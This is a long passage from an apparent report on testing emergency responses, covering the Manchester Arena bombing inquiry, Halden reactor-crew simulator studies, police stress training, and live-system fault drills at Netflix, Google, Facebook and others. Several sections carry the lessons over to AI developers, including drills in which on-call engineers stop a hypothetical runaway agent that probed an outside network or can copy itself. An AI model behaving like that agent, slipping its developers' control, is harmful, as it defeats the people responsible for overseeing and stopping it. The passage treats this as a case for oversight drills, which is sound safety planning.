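The failures went well beyond those reported from the Trafford Centre exercise. The services had no radio channel that their control rooms could share, the arena's own medical provision was inadequate, and the police officers who reached the injured first lacked the training to treat them. Almost all the senior commanders told Saunders that it was not their job to check whether subordinates had done what they should, but he disagreed. At least two of the services had what he called single points of failure, and a senior officer who had checked when he took up his post could have quickly corrected serious omissions. An exercise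 can show that one person gets overloaded, but to show that nobody above will notice, the organisers have to let the omission continue instead of stepping in.

The armed response worked, and so did parts of the medical response. The ambulance service used a draft plan for sending each casualty to the hospital best equipped to treat their injuries, and hospital staff were waiting when they arrived.

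### Foresight or hindsight

Saunders called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity" to plan for such an attack. On this reading, the exercise identified the failure in advance and the police did not act on it. A sceptic would answer that after any disaster, investigators who search enough old files will find a warning that fits.

The sceptic has a point, because Greater Manchester Police carried out more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing. Suppose, using invented figures, that each exercise produced ten findings and that each finding had a 1% chance of resembling some failure on the night by luck. Investigators could then expect ten matches among 1,000 findings. If the matches were independent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A match on its own is therefore almost no evidence of foresight.

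In July 2016, Exercise Sherman simulated a terrorist attack in the City Room, where the real attack took place ten months later. Choosing the right room did not protect the people in it, and the match between the exercise and the attack is weaker than it sounds. The inquiry's own barrister said that all the issues raised by the exercises arose on the night in some form, "to a greater or lesser extent", but that comparison is loose enough to fit almost any two emergencies.

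The finding about the duty officer is different because people singled it out before the attack, without the benefit of hindsight. The inspectorate did so in November 2016, six months earlier. Its inspectors may have heard about Winchester Accord, so the two warnings may not be fully independent. The finding was also specific. The inspectorate identified the role, the cause (too many tasks at once) and the conditions in which the role would fail, and it failed in those conditions during the attack. According to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*, the inquiry found that by 2017 the force was well aware of the problem and had taken inadequate steps to address it. Greater Manchester Police accepted that it had failed to act on learning from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

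Sexton's own evidence raises a harder objection. He told the inquiry that he was not overwhelmed, and that he chose not to tell the other services about Operation Plato because he feared they would not send responders into the City Room. If that is right, the exercise found a real fault, but that fault did not cause his silence. Saunders ruled that Sexton "simply had too much to do". The difficulty of reaching him by phone supports the ruling, because a decision to withhold the information would not explain why his line was engaged.

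The first reading is the better one for the duty officer, but it is fairly weak for most of the rest of the response. Fixing this one fault might not have rescued the response. With an assistant to answer his phone, Sexton might have told the fire service in minutes, but the control rooms would still have lacked a shared channel and the commanders might still have failed to meet. The police had a year to repair a known fault, but we can only guess how much the repair would have achieved.

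### What people remembered afterwards

Even after a real attack, the organisations struggled to learn what had happened. In March 2018 the chief constable wrote to Lord Kerslake, who was leading an earlier review, that the police had informed the fire service, the ambulance service and the military about Operation Plato within minutes. This was wrong, and the police corrected it the next working day. Saunders was more worried that, over nine months after the attack, the force's senior leaders still had not understood that the duty officer had told nobody. Sexton made his first witness statement in December 2019, two and a half years after the attack.

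People had also written inaccurate notes of important phone calls, which investigators could correct only because recordings existed. Senior fire officers had used mobile phones, and for many of those calls the inquiry had only conflicting memories to rely on. Saunders recommended that commanders carry recording devices and use them in exercises too. He noticed that some of the debriefing questionnaires contained little critical detail, though he detected no unwillingness to learn.

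If people misremember even a night as serious as the 2017 attack, an exercise debrief that relies on memory deserves some suspicion. Faulty memory may be one reason why reports of Winchester Accord differ on how late the fire engines were.

The same caution applies when people remember exercises fondly. In 2020 Skryabina and colleagues, whose earlier review had found little research of this kind, published a study of health staff who responded to the 2017 attacks. It improves on much of the older research because the staff had faced a real emergency and could say what earlier exercises had contributed. But the evidence is still self-reported. A nurse who coped well may credit an exercise when she would have coped anyway, and one who coped badly may not want to discuss it. These accounts are better for learning how an exercise might help, for instance by making a plan familiar, than for measuring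 how much it does.

### Why inquiries see the worst exercises

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, particularly when the response seems to have gone badly, so the exercises they examine are a biased sample. The bias is easy to underestimate. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 organisations each find a serious fault in an exercise, and 100 of them later face a real emergency.

| (Invented figures) | Fault repaired | Fault left alone |
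|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 800 | 200 |
| Those that later face an emergency | 80 | 20 |
| Those that respond badly | 4 | 10 |

If inquiries follow all 14 bad responses, they will find a neglected warning in 10 of them, or 71%. A reader of their reports would conclude that organisations usually ignore what they learn, although only 20% of these organisations did. No inquiry examines the 76 that repaired the fault and responded well, or the 10 that ignored it and were lucky.

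An inquiry is therefore a poor guide to how often exercises fail or managers neglect the results, but it is very useful for learning how a known fault survives, because investigators with legal powers can trace a finding from person to person. In Manchester they could show that the repair was slow, that it addressed only part of the problem, and that a later commander had never heard of it.

A fairer sample would start with exercises. The Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest, Issue 2* comes closer because it analyses lessons from more than a decade of British emergency exercises, whether or not a disaster followed. To estimate how much exercises help, analysts would also need to know which faults the organisations repaired and how each performed in its next emergency. Organisations that write up and share their lessons are also probably more diligent than the rest, so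 this sample is biased in the opposite direction.

### A finding stays open until a retest

According to a timeline from Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, the services had a shared radio channel in the same month as the May 2017 bombing, and control rooms tested it three times a day. In June they got a dedicated line to the police duty officer. The timeline is the service's own account of its improvements, so it is probably flattering. But if the dates are right, the services took about six weeks to make two changes that bear directly on what had gone wrong at the Trafford Centre a year earlier, so the obstacle had not been technical.

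Neither change proves that the fault has gone. A channel test shows that the equipment works, but not that a busy commander will think to use it. A dedicated line guarantees that the duty officer's phone will ring, but he may be unable to answer it. In November 2017 the services held Exercise Powerhouse, a much better test of the new arrangements because it came without notice and included the control room. The service's later timeline describes eight more joint exercises in early 2019. It reports that the principles of joint working held up well, but that radio communications and bringing commanders together still needed improvement. Both had failed on the night, nearly two years earlier.

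Organisations commonly close a finding once someone has carried out the corrective action, such as giving a briefing or installing a phone. By that rule, the Manchester police and their partners could have closed theirs in February 2017. It is safer to keep a finding open until people have successfully repeated the failed step under the conditions in which it failed. For the duty officer, that means an unannounced test of the first half-hour of an attack, with the other services all ringing at once. A suitable standard would be that a fire commander learns of Operation Plato within five minutes. One successful retest is weak evidence of a fix, because an unreliable step can still work once, but it is much stronger evidence than a completed briefing.

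The on-call engineer at an AI developer is in much the same position as the duty officer. On Sunday night she has to stop the agent, work out what it reached, wake an executive and answer the owner of the probed network, all in the same hour. If a drill shows that she cannot do all this, the company will probably add a second engineer to the rota and close the finding. It should keep the finding open until two engineers have managed the same scenario in a night drill, with all of those calls coming in.

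## How performance in easy exercises compares with performance under stress

Repeating a failed step under the conditions in which it failed is worthwhile only if those conditions substantially affect performance. To measure this effect, researchers have to put the same people, or two similar groups, through an easy and a hard version of one task. Few have done this with working professionals. Two of the better examples come from nuclear control rooms, where the hard version took away information, and from police shooting practice, where it added fear.

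### Fourteen reactor crews and one kind of accident

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, brought 14 crews of licensed operators to its nuclear control room simulator. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) gives each crew's times. (HRA stands for human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task.) Each crew had a shift supervisor and two reactor operators, and crew members had worked at their plant for 21 years on average. An expert answered their phone calls, playing the field workers and managers they would normally ring.

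The accident was a broken tube in a steam generator. In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water runs through thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. When a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side of the plant, and the crew has to find which of three generators is leaking and seal it off. The crews normally practised this twice a year.

In the plain version, radiation alarms went off almost immediately. In the complex version, a steam pipe broke at nearly the same moment as the tube. Valves closed off the steam lines automatically, and the organisers also disabled the remaining radiation readings on the steam side. The crews could still find the leak, mainly from the rising water level in the damaged generator. They had 20 minutes in the plain version and 25 in the complex one. All 14 crews did both versions, and the researchers varied the order so that practice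 would not explain the difference in performance.

Thirteen of the 14 crews succeeded in the plain version. The researchers counted one of these as a success even though it took nearly 22 minutes, because it had correctly started with the procedure for small leaks. Only seven crews met the time limit in the complex version, even though the limit was five minutes longer. Every crew took longer than in the plain version, and the median time rose from about 15 minutes to about 26. The slowest crew needed 45 minutes. All the crews eventually sealed off the right generator.

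The same crews faced a loss of feedwater, in which the steam generators stop receiving water. The crew must then cool the reactor directly before the generators boil dry, and the procedure tells them to start when the level falls below 12% in two of the three generators. In the hard version, two of the three gauges stuck just above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started. Technical problems limited the usable results to ten crews. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) reports that none of the ten was late in the plain version and seven were late in the hard one.

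| Task | Failures, easier version | Failures, harder version | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and seal off the leaking generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | No radiation readings; a second fault |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 | One way of cooling was unavailable |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 | A pump failure weakened the usual method |
| Start direct cooling before the generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Two false gauges; a weakened pump |
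| Isolate a leaking valve | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | The indicator falsely showed "closed" |

Performance collapsed in three of the five tasks, and in all three the crews' information was missing or false. When crews knew what they had to do, they did it about as well in the complex version as in the plain one. They even cooled the reactor slightly better in the complex version. In the plain version, four crews released steam too fast and set off an automatic protection system, which could not happen in the complex version because the steam lines were shut.

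The samples are small. With seven failures among 14 crews, the true failure rate for that task could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%. The organisers also chose rare combinations of faults to produce failures, and they set stricter limits than is normal in a safety analysis. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often operators fail in real plants, but they are good evidence of how much worse a skilled crew can do on one version of an accident than on another.

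### What the easy version predicted

Each crew did both versions, and the published times show that passing the easier, plain version did not predict passing the complex one. Of the 13 crews that passed the plain version, six (46%) met the limit in the complex version, compared with seven of all 14 crews (50%). The seventh was the only crew that failed the plain version.

Speed in the plain version was slightly more informative. Five of the seven fastest crews later met the limit in the complex version, compared with two of the seven slowest. The rank correlation between the two sets of times is about 0.4, where 1 means the crews finished in the same order both times and 0 means the orders were unrelated. This modest relationship may not be real, since chance would produce a split at least as favourable to the fast crews about one time in seven. The slowest crew in the complex version had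 come seventh in the plain one.

An organisation that records only that someone passed an easy exercise loses the more useful part of the result, which is the margin. If an on-call engineer stops a simulated agent in nine minutes against a limit of ten, harder conditions can add at most one minute before the engineer misses the limit.

### Why the crews diverged

Diagnosis caused almost all of the delay. According to the pilot-phase report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supported the study, crews in the plain version took an average of seven minutes to get from the general emergency procedure to the one for a broken tube. Crews in the complex version took almost 21. After opening the right procedure, they took about five minutes to seal off the generator in the plain version and six in the complex one.

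In the plain version, all 14 crews reached the right procedure from the same step, in which operators check for radiation. That step no longer worked in the complex version because closed steam lines kept radiation from reaching the detectors. Few if any crews had considered this, so they took the absence of radiation as evidence against a leak. The crews then proceeded in different ways. Six began a procedure for ending the emergency water supply to the reactor, and four of these had to go back to the general procedure. Most crews finally acted on their own understanding of the rising water level, without an instruction that fitted the situation.

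Teamwork explains some of the differences between crews. In one crew, the reactor operator suggested the right procedure, but the supervisor favoured another, and they argued in long, unstructured meetings. In another, somebody mentioned a broken tube and nobody acted on it. Poor communication occurred in the plain version as well as the complex one. While lowering the pressure in the plain version, an operator closed a valve far too early and told his colleagues, but none of them noticed that the pressure was wrong.

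### A valve that looked closed

Late in the complex version, each crew opened a relief valve to lower the pressure and then sent the command to close it. The valve stayed slightly open. The indicator correctly showed "open" for seven crews and incorrectly showed "closed" for the other seven. Both groups had five minutes to shut a second valve that would stop the leak.

All seven crews with the correct indicator shut the valve in time, taking 50 seconds on average. The seven crews with the false indicator all missed the time limit. One was 53 seconds late, three took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never shut the valve. A difference in skill cannot explain this, because the crews with the false indicator included five of the seven that had found the broken tube in time.

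The test was almost unfair. Bye and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone would look beyond the indicator within five minutes, because the procedure's next steps led the crews to other work and the clearest signs of a leak appeared only later. But a real fault can be just as hard to spot, and a team that has practised only with accurate instruments has little reason to doubt them.

### How well analysts predicted the results

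Thirteen teams of human reliability analysts estimated how likely the crews were to fail each task, without knowing how the crews had done. Most teams recognised the two hardest tasks in the tube accident, but many of their estimates for those tasks were too low. Even after excluding the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the teams' estimates differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 in the tube accident and about 10 in the feedwater accident. No method consistently gave estimates that were too high or too low.

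The NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), traces much of the optimism to how analysts accounted for crews' thinking. Many assumed that good procedures would lead every crew down the same path. Some left diagnosis out of their analysis of the hardest tasks, and others identified the right difficulties but did not raise their error estimates to match.

All seven crews that missed the deadline for cooling the reactor directly started doing so soon afterwards, in time to prevent damage to the core. Most analysts had assumed that such a crew would probably keep failing. An evaluator who stops an exercise at the first missed deadline can't observe this kind of recovery.

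A smaller American study by Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Three crews all handled a standard broken tube, but three of four failed when an earlier accident had hidden the break. All four also failed a task in which a broken electrical panel made the important signals hard to pick out among other alarms.

Jackson's method for judging a plan, described earlier, depends on estimates of how often each step will fail. The Halden results suggest that specialists can usefully list what might go wrong, but that an organisation should not rely on their estimates of failure rates for untested conditions.

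### Police officers under fire

A reactor simulator can mislead people, but it does not make them afraid of getting hurt. Dutch researchers came closer to creating that fear in a pilot study, *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010). Seven officers did the same exercise twice, once against a harmless opponent and once against an opponent who occasionally shot at them with coloured soap cartridges. Under threat, they acted faster and shot less accurately.

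*Reality-based practice under pressure improves handgun shooting performance of police officers* (Oudejans, 2008) tested whether training could prevent this. Nine officers practised against an opponent who fired back, while eight practised on cardboard targets. Each officer had three one-hour sessions and fired 72 rounds in total. Before and after the training, each officer took 30 shots at cardboard targets and 30 at an opponent who fired back.

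At first, both groups shot worse under fire than at cardboard targets. After the training, only the officers who had practised on cardboard still shot worse under fire. Both groups had fired the same number of rounds, so extra practice does not explain the difference. In a later study of 27 officers, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) found that the benefit remained four months after the training.

The groups were small, and the officers who improved had in effect practised the test. They may have become less anxious in general, or they may only have got used to soap cartridges. The difference matters when preparing staff for an emergency that will differ from the exercise. It matters less if an organisation wants people to get used to one specific experience, such as a phone call at 02:40 asking them to shut down a training run.

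Performance under stress also depends on what people practise. Renden, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2017) found in *Effects of reflex-based self-defence training on police performance* that officers did better in simulated high-pressure arrests after learning to anticipate attacks and to build their response on natural reflexes. Regular police training had no such effect. For engineers, the nearest equivalent is probably a shutdown procedure simple enough for a frightened person to follow, with few steps and nothing to remember.

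### Stress inoculation training

The police exercises belong to a broader tradition, stress inoculation training, which the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum developed. Trainees first learn how stress affects them, then practise ways of coping, such as controlling their breathing or talking themselves through a task, and finally use these skills while the trainer gradually raises the pressure. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a meta-analysis covering sport and other high-pressure work, describes pressure training as a development of this approach. "Pressure" here means anything, from an audience to a gun, that makes it more important to perform well on a particular occasion.

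Saunders and colleagues (1996) pooled 37 studies of stress inoculation training, with 1,837 participants in total, and found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. This evidence is much broader than the police experiments, but it combines many kinds of people, tasks and stress, so it is weak evidence about any single job.

It is harder to establish whether the benefit carries over to new kinds of stress. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) trained people for one stressor, then tested them with an unfamiliar stressor or task, and found that the benefit largely remained. That is encouraging for organisations, which cannot know what their next incident will be like. But a short experimental task is very different from a night-time incident in which an engineer has to diagnose a fault, wake an executive and answer an angry stranger.

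The gradual approach suits training better than validation, which allows no warm-up. An engineer who has never stopped an agent should learn the steps calmly before facing a night drill, because otherwise she will learn little from the drill except that she doesn't know them.

### Fear and missing information

Researchers have proposed several ways that stress makes people perform worse. Attention narrows to what seems most urgent, which helps people ignore distractions but can also make them miss an important clue. People under stress also hold less in working memory, the small amount of information they can keep in mind while using it. Communication also tends to suffer, because people absorbed in a task stop telling colleagues what they are doing and don't take in what colleagues tell them.

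At Halden, crews dealing with the loss of feedwater had the generators' level trends in front of them but were so absorbed in restoring the water supply that they did not question whether the levels made sense. Liao and colleagues also describe operators who followed procedures word for word, in some cases waiting for the plant's condition to worsen until it matched the wording. They suggest that operators may do this to save mental effort under stress.

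Much of what looks like stress at Halden was probably absorption in the work rather than fear. When the crews cooled the reactor in the complex version, the researchers saw almost no sign of time pressure, and signs of stress in only two crews. The crews with the false valve indicator believed the valve was closed, so they had little reason to be frightened, and calm people would also act on a false reading.

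The two problems need different remedies. The reactor crews needed an independent reading to show that their valve was open, the habit of checking that reading, and a better understanding of when their instruments could mislead them. Practice under threat would not have revealed the open valve. An officer who shoots less accurately under fire can already see the target, so practice under pressure might help him, but a second source of information would not.

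Missing information and fear can be studied with different exercises. To study missing information, organisers can show a rested team a false dashboard on a weekday morning and measure how long someone takes to check the network traffic instead. To study fear, they can leave every tool working and raise the personal stakes, for example by having the person who gives the order explain it to the board the same week. Tiredness is a separate factor, and neither the Halden study nor the police experiments tested people who had just woken up.

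### How much realism is worth paying for

In the police experiments, practice on cardboard targets did not prepare officers for an opponent who shoots. This partly supports the saying among soldiers and athletes that people should train as they fight, but it doesn't show that adding realism always improves a scenario.

Stress can interfere with learning. In *The risk of being shot at*, a field experiment with 36 armed officers at a shooting workshop, stress impaired the officers' working memory, but those in the more realistic exercise felt that they had learned more. They may have been right, because people can gain confidence and practical skill while remembering fewer details. Either way, it would help to hold the debrief after participants have calmed down.

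Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed studies that compared expensive medical simulators with simple ones, and found that trainees who used the expensive ones later performed little or no better. A cheap simulator is enough if it includes the part of the task that people need to learn.

The most damaging complication at Halden was one false indicator, which costs almost nothing to reproduce. Organisers with a limited budget should first identify which condition could make the response fail and reproduce it faithfully, then work on making the setting look realistic.

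### From reactor crews and marksmen to engineers and executives

An on-call engineer at an AI developer has more in common with a reactor operator than with a marksman. Engineers and operators both work out what is happening from screens, follow written procedures and depend on people they reach by phone. The lesson about false indicators should carry over well to AI incidents, because it depends on how people use instruments and very little on nuclear physics.

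The size of the drop may be different in AI incidents. Halden's crews had detailed procedures and had rehearsed their accident twice a year, so an engineer who has never dealt with a runaway agent would probably start from a lower level. But those procedures misled several crews, and an engineer with a brief procedure who knows the cluster well might start thinking for herself sooner. The difference in speed is clearer, because a leaking steam generator gave the crews about 20 minutes and an agent that can copy itself may leave less time.

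The police results apply less well to AI incidents. Shooting is a physical skill that takes seconds, and the officers were afraid of pain. An executive deciding whether to pause a training run has longer to think and is more likely to fear making an expensive mistake or being blamed for one. That fear may cause hesitation, whereas the officers acted hastily. The experiments make it unwise to assume that someone who promptly orders a pause in a meeting-room exercise will do so when the order has real consequences, but they do not show whether that person would act too slowly or too hastily.

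A developer could get better figures by copying Halden's design on a small scale. Each on-call team would do the same drill twice, once with working tools and once with a misleading dashboard, and half the teams would start with the harder version. With six or eight teams, the company would learn roughly how many minutes a misleading dashboard adds to its staff's response, and whether the teams that do best with working tools still do best without them. That would be too few teams to measure a failure rate precisely.

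## Deliberate failures in live systems: Facebook's drills and the 2021 outage

Halden's crews worked in a simulator because nobody would break a tube in a working reactor to see how the operators coped. Large software companies can run a similar test on live systems because they have enough servers to switch some off while customers are using the service. They then see whether the remaining machines and the people on call can manage. Engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they run it as a regular series of experiments. Facebook had been doing it for years when its services went offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021.

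### From one server to an imaginary earthquake

Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that disables live servers at random. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) compares it to preparing for a flat tyre. A driver who has a spare may not know whether it is inflated or remember how to fit it, and could check both by puncturing a tyre at home every Sunday afternoon. Doing this with a car would be slow and expensive, but disabling a rented server costs almost nothing.

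A server may disappear because of a power cut, a failed disk or a broken network link. ACM Queue points out that the result is the same whatever the cause, so Netflix's engineers can test for the loss of a server without predicting why it will happen. According to O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, they run Chaos Monkey, the program that performs these tests, during working hours. This is sensible because engineers are at their desks to deal with any damage, but it makes the program a much weaker test of the night shift's response than of the servers.

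Google's exercises involve the whole company. Its engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes an annual event lasting several days in which Google breaks live systems and bars key staff, specialists and managers from helping.

In one exercise, organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a data centre that ran many internal systems. Some teams tried to keep their services going on the workstations at their desks, so the organisers disconnected the headquarters too. Losing the data centre had also disrupted Google's login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations anyway. Offices elsewhere should have taken over the on-call work, but the change that would send alerts to them depended on a system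 that was down. The system for tracking approvals switched to its backup correctly, but no one could use it to approve anything because everyone with the authority to approve changes or name a different approver was in Mountain View.

Google also had a written plan for emergency communications. In the first exercise, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it and discovered that the line held only 40. During a simulated power cut, a data centre had to buy diesel without the usual approvers. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed most of these faults.

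Krishnan also explains how Google limits the damage. Technical experts review every test, which must come with a plan for reversing it. During the exercise, a command centre acts as the control team, watching all the tests and calling one off if necessary. A team may skip a test by admitting that its service would fail, but not by claiming that it would pass.

Real disasters still brought surprises. Network Computing reports that Google's equipment held up well during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but that employees overwhelmed the incident managers with messages about flooded homes and lost electricity. In a later exercise, the organisers bombarded the managers with similar messages.

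### A Facebook drain test, step by step

Facebook's disaster programme dates from the same hurricane. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of test. Several times a week, Facebook "drained" a data centre by redirecting its users' requests and much of its internal work to other sites. Once a quarter, it ran a harder "storm" test, in which engineers also stopped copying data and isolated the site from the network.

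A drain test starts from the hypothesis that Facebook can empty a data centre without users noticing. The organisers pick the site they have tested least recently and vary the time of day, so some tests fall at peak hours.

To limit the damage from a drill, a written procedure lists each task, the tasks that must come before it, and the conditions that must hold before it can start. Software called Maelstrom then carries out the procedure. It might move web traffic in five steps of 20%, pausing after each so that the other sites can adjust to the extra load.

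The fault is partly simulated, because Maelstrom treats a normally working data centre as if it were failing. But the traffic and the strain on the other sites are real. Throughout the test, Maelstrom measures error rates, the load on each service and the time each task takes.

If a service is in an unexpected state, or a task takes much longer than usual, Maelstrom stops and alerts an operator. This happened only once in several dozen tests. But stopping does not always end the harm. In one test, web traffic returned to a data centre while a service it needed was still switched off. Errors began 55 minutes into the test and continued until minute 375, when that service came back. The engineers then added this dependency to the procedure.

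Facebook's earliest drain tests involved only its web servers and took more than ten hours, with many interruptions. By 2018 Maelstrom could move all user traffic out of any data centre in under 40 minutes, and Facebook had used the same procedures in more than 100 real incidents. This record is unusually good evidence that the procedures work, but it is mostly evidence about software, because the tests ran automatically and operators heard about one only when something unexpected happened.

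### Cutting the power

Facebook kept the electricity on in its early drills, SiliconANGLE (2016) reported. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, describes a harder test in *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026). Engineers cut the power to a whole region, a group of data-centre buildings that share power and network connections. Meta's systems could already handle the loss of a smaller unit, but a region is typically 50 to 60 times that size.

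Engineers can pause a drain test after any step, but they cannot stop a power cut partway, so they have to limit the damage beforehand. Meta first tested regions that were not yet in service and replicas of working ones, then its newest and smallest working regions, and finally large ones. The engineers also decided in advance that they would accept brief errors and a set number of failed server racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to buildings or lasting effects outside the region.

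Facebook's drill organisers took no precautions just before the power went off. They then waited about as long as responders typically would in a real incident before moving work away from the region. Without that wait, a drill measures how the system copes with an ideal response.

The project also exposed a fault in the shutdown process. When a region loses power, a signal triggers an orderly shutdown of its services. The signal also shut down the software coordinating the process, which left some services running with nothing to stop them. Meta changed the coordinating software so that it could ignore the signal.

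### The outage of 4 October 2021

A private network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres around the world, and engineers often take parts of it offline for maintenance. During one of these jobs, a command meant to check available capacity disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but it had a bug. Facebook (2021) described these events the next day in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a company spokesman declined to add anything.

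The name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, failed next. They were still running, but they could not reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to find them. This works well when one site has a bad connection, because requests then go to another site, but on 4 October all the sites lost contact with the data centres at the same time.

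Engineers now had to repair a network they normally reached through that same network. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) confirms that the outage affected the internal tools and systems they used every day. They had also lost out-of-band access, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main one fails. According to BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance*, Facebook's report acknowledges both losses and describes an on-site recovery.

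Facebook makes its data centres hard to enter, so sending engineers there took extra time. Zof AI, a software vendor and a weaker source than Facebook, says companies across the industry asked whether their own staff could still badge into their buildings.

Once the backbone was working again, the surge from restarting every service at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in its storm drills, and its engineers raised the load gradually and brought the services back without another general failure. But Facebook acknowledged that no storm drill had ever simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

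The omission follows from Facebook's definition of a disaster. In 2018 Veeraraghavan and colleagues assumed that a disaster would affect only a fraction of the company's infrastructure, because hurricanes and earthquakes are local and engineers released software changes one location at a time. Draining a data centre requires another site to take the work and a network to carry it, so a procedure that had passed hundreds of tests was useless without the backbone.

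Facebook could have tested the part of its response that slowed the repair without cutting its whole backbone, which would have caused the outage. Organisers could block a team's usual access to a few routers, leave the service running, and time how long the team takes to reach them another way. Such a drill puts almost no customers at risk, and it would have shown whether the emergency connection depended on the network it was meant to restore.

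### When the repair tools fail too

Facebook's responders faced a severe form of the shared cause described earlier, in which one fault disables both a service and the means of repairing it. Companies can easily forget that their own repair staff, and not just their customers, depend on their systems.

OpenAI had a similar experience on 11 December 2024. The company explains in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* that it had installed a new monitoring program on its clusters, the large groups of servers that run its models. The program sent so many requests that it overwhelmed the control plane, the software that engineers use to manage a cluster. The engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the program. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked some of the requests and added capacity to the control plane until it responded well enough for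 them to remove the program.

Two larger outages followed in late 2025. On 19 October a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, deleted the internet addresses for one of its main databases. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers had to repair key internal tools before they could continue the recovery. On 18 November an oversized file crashed the software that carries traffic for Cloudflare's customers, who include a large share of the world's websites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that the crash also stopped most people from logging in through the company's access service.

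The published timelines make it possible to separate the time spent finding the cause from the time spent acting on it:

| Outage | From the first alert or error to finding the cause | From finding the cause to the first major recovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 3 minutes | 80 minutes (first cluster working) |
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 minutes | 107 minutes (database addresses restored) |
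| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 129 minutes | 53 minutes (most traffic restored) |

Cloudflare's outage resembles the Halden accidents, where crews lost most of their time to diagnosis. Its network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. They grew more suspicious when Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down by coincidence. OpenAI's engineers diagnosed their problem almost immediately, then spent the next 80 minutes trying to get access to the system. An exercise that measures only the total time would not show this difference, and a company could spend a year improving its alerts when its real problem was getting engineers into the system.

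One reasonably well-tested remedy is to have recovery tools that work without the system they are meant to restore. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Meta in which a faulty update made a scheduler, the software that starts and stops other programs, shut down a service that the scheduler itself needed. The scheduler stopped, so engineers could not reverse the update in the normal way. But Meta had built and tested separate tools that could start a program without the scheduler, and the engineers used these to bring the scheduler back. Because Meta released updates in stages, the fault had reached only one data centre, and engineers could move its users to others.

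Even so, Lopreiato and colleagues found that engineers rarely used the recovery tools, and Meta now requires its teams to practise with them. Cloudflare also concluded that its staff needed practice. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company protects its own systems with its own products, so a general outage can block the routes its engineers need. Before 2026, only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

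### How far live tests validate a response

The case for testing on live systems is strong. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) argues that staging, the practice copy on which engineers try out changes, cannot reproduce the complexity of the real system. In OpenAI's outage, for example, the monitoring program had worked on a staging cluster and caused trouble only on clusters above a certain size. Slides by Datadog (2023), a company that sells monitoring software, describe another fault. In March 2023 a security patch restarted a networking component that Datadog did not normally restart, and machines lost their connections. Restarting it on a few live machines would probably have exposed the problem months earlier.

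There is much less evidence that the practice reduces outages. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of them from vendors' websites. The review shows what practitioners recommend, but it does not compare companies that inject faults with similar companies that do not.

The main objection is that engineers can test only the faults that they think of and dare to cause. *FastFI* (2026), a paper on fault injection, cites a method used at Netflix that partly addresses the problem of faults nobody thinks of. It treats the search for dangerous faults as a logic puzzle, in which a program works out the smallest combinations of failures that could break a service, including combinations that no engineer had considered. The program still chooses from a supplied list of components and faults, so it would miss a problem outside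 that list, such as the only person with a password being on a flight.

A better approach is to test the loss of something regardless of the cause, as Netflix does with its servers. Facebook only needed to ask what its engineers would do without the backbone, which didn't require foreseeing a bug in an audit tool. A list of everything the responders use would have been enough to prompt that question.

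The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Meta's progress from empty regions to busy ones shows that a company can learn to run riskier tests, but no company will switch off everything at once. Even smaller tests can go wrong. Krishnan reports that DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. In Google's *Emergency Response*, engineers admit that one test caused a longer outage than it should have because they had never checked their procedure for reversing it.

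Recovery is also easy to leave out of a test. After AWS restored its database addresses, a system that manages its servers tried to reconnect to all of them at once. It had so many servers to reach that attempts expired before it could finish them, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and engineers took another three hours to clear the backlog. Facebook had rehearsed a mass restart and avoided a second failure. AWS promised to add tests of this recovery process only after its own outage.

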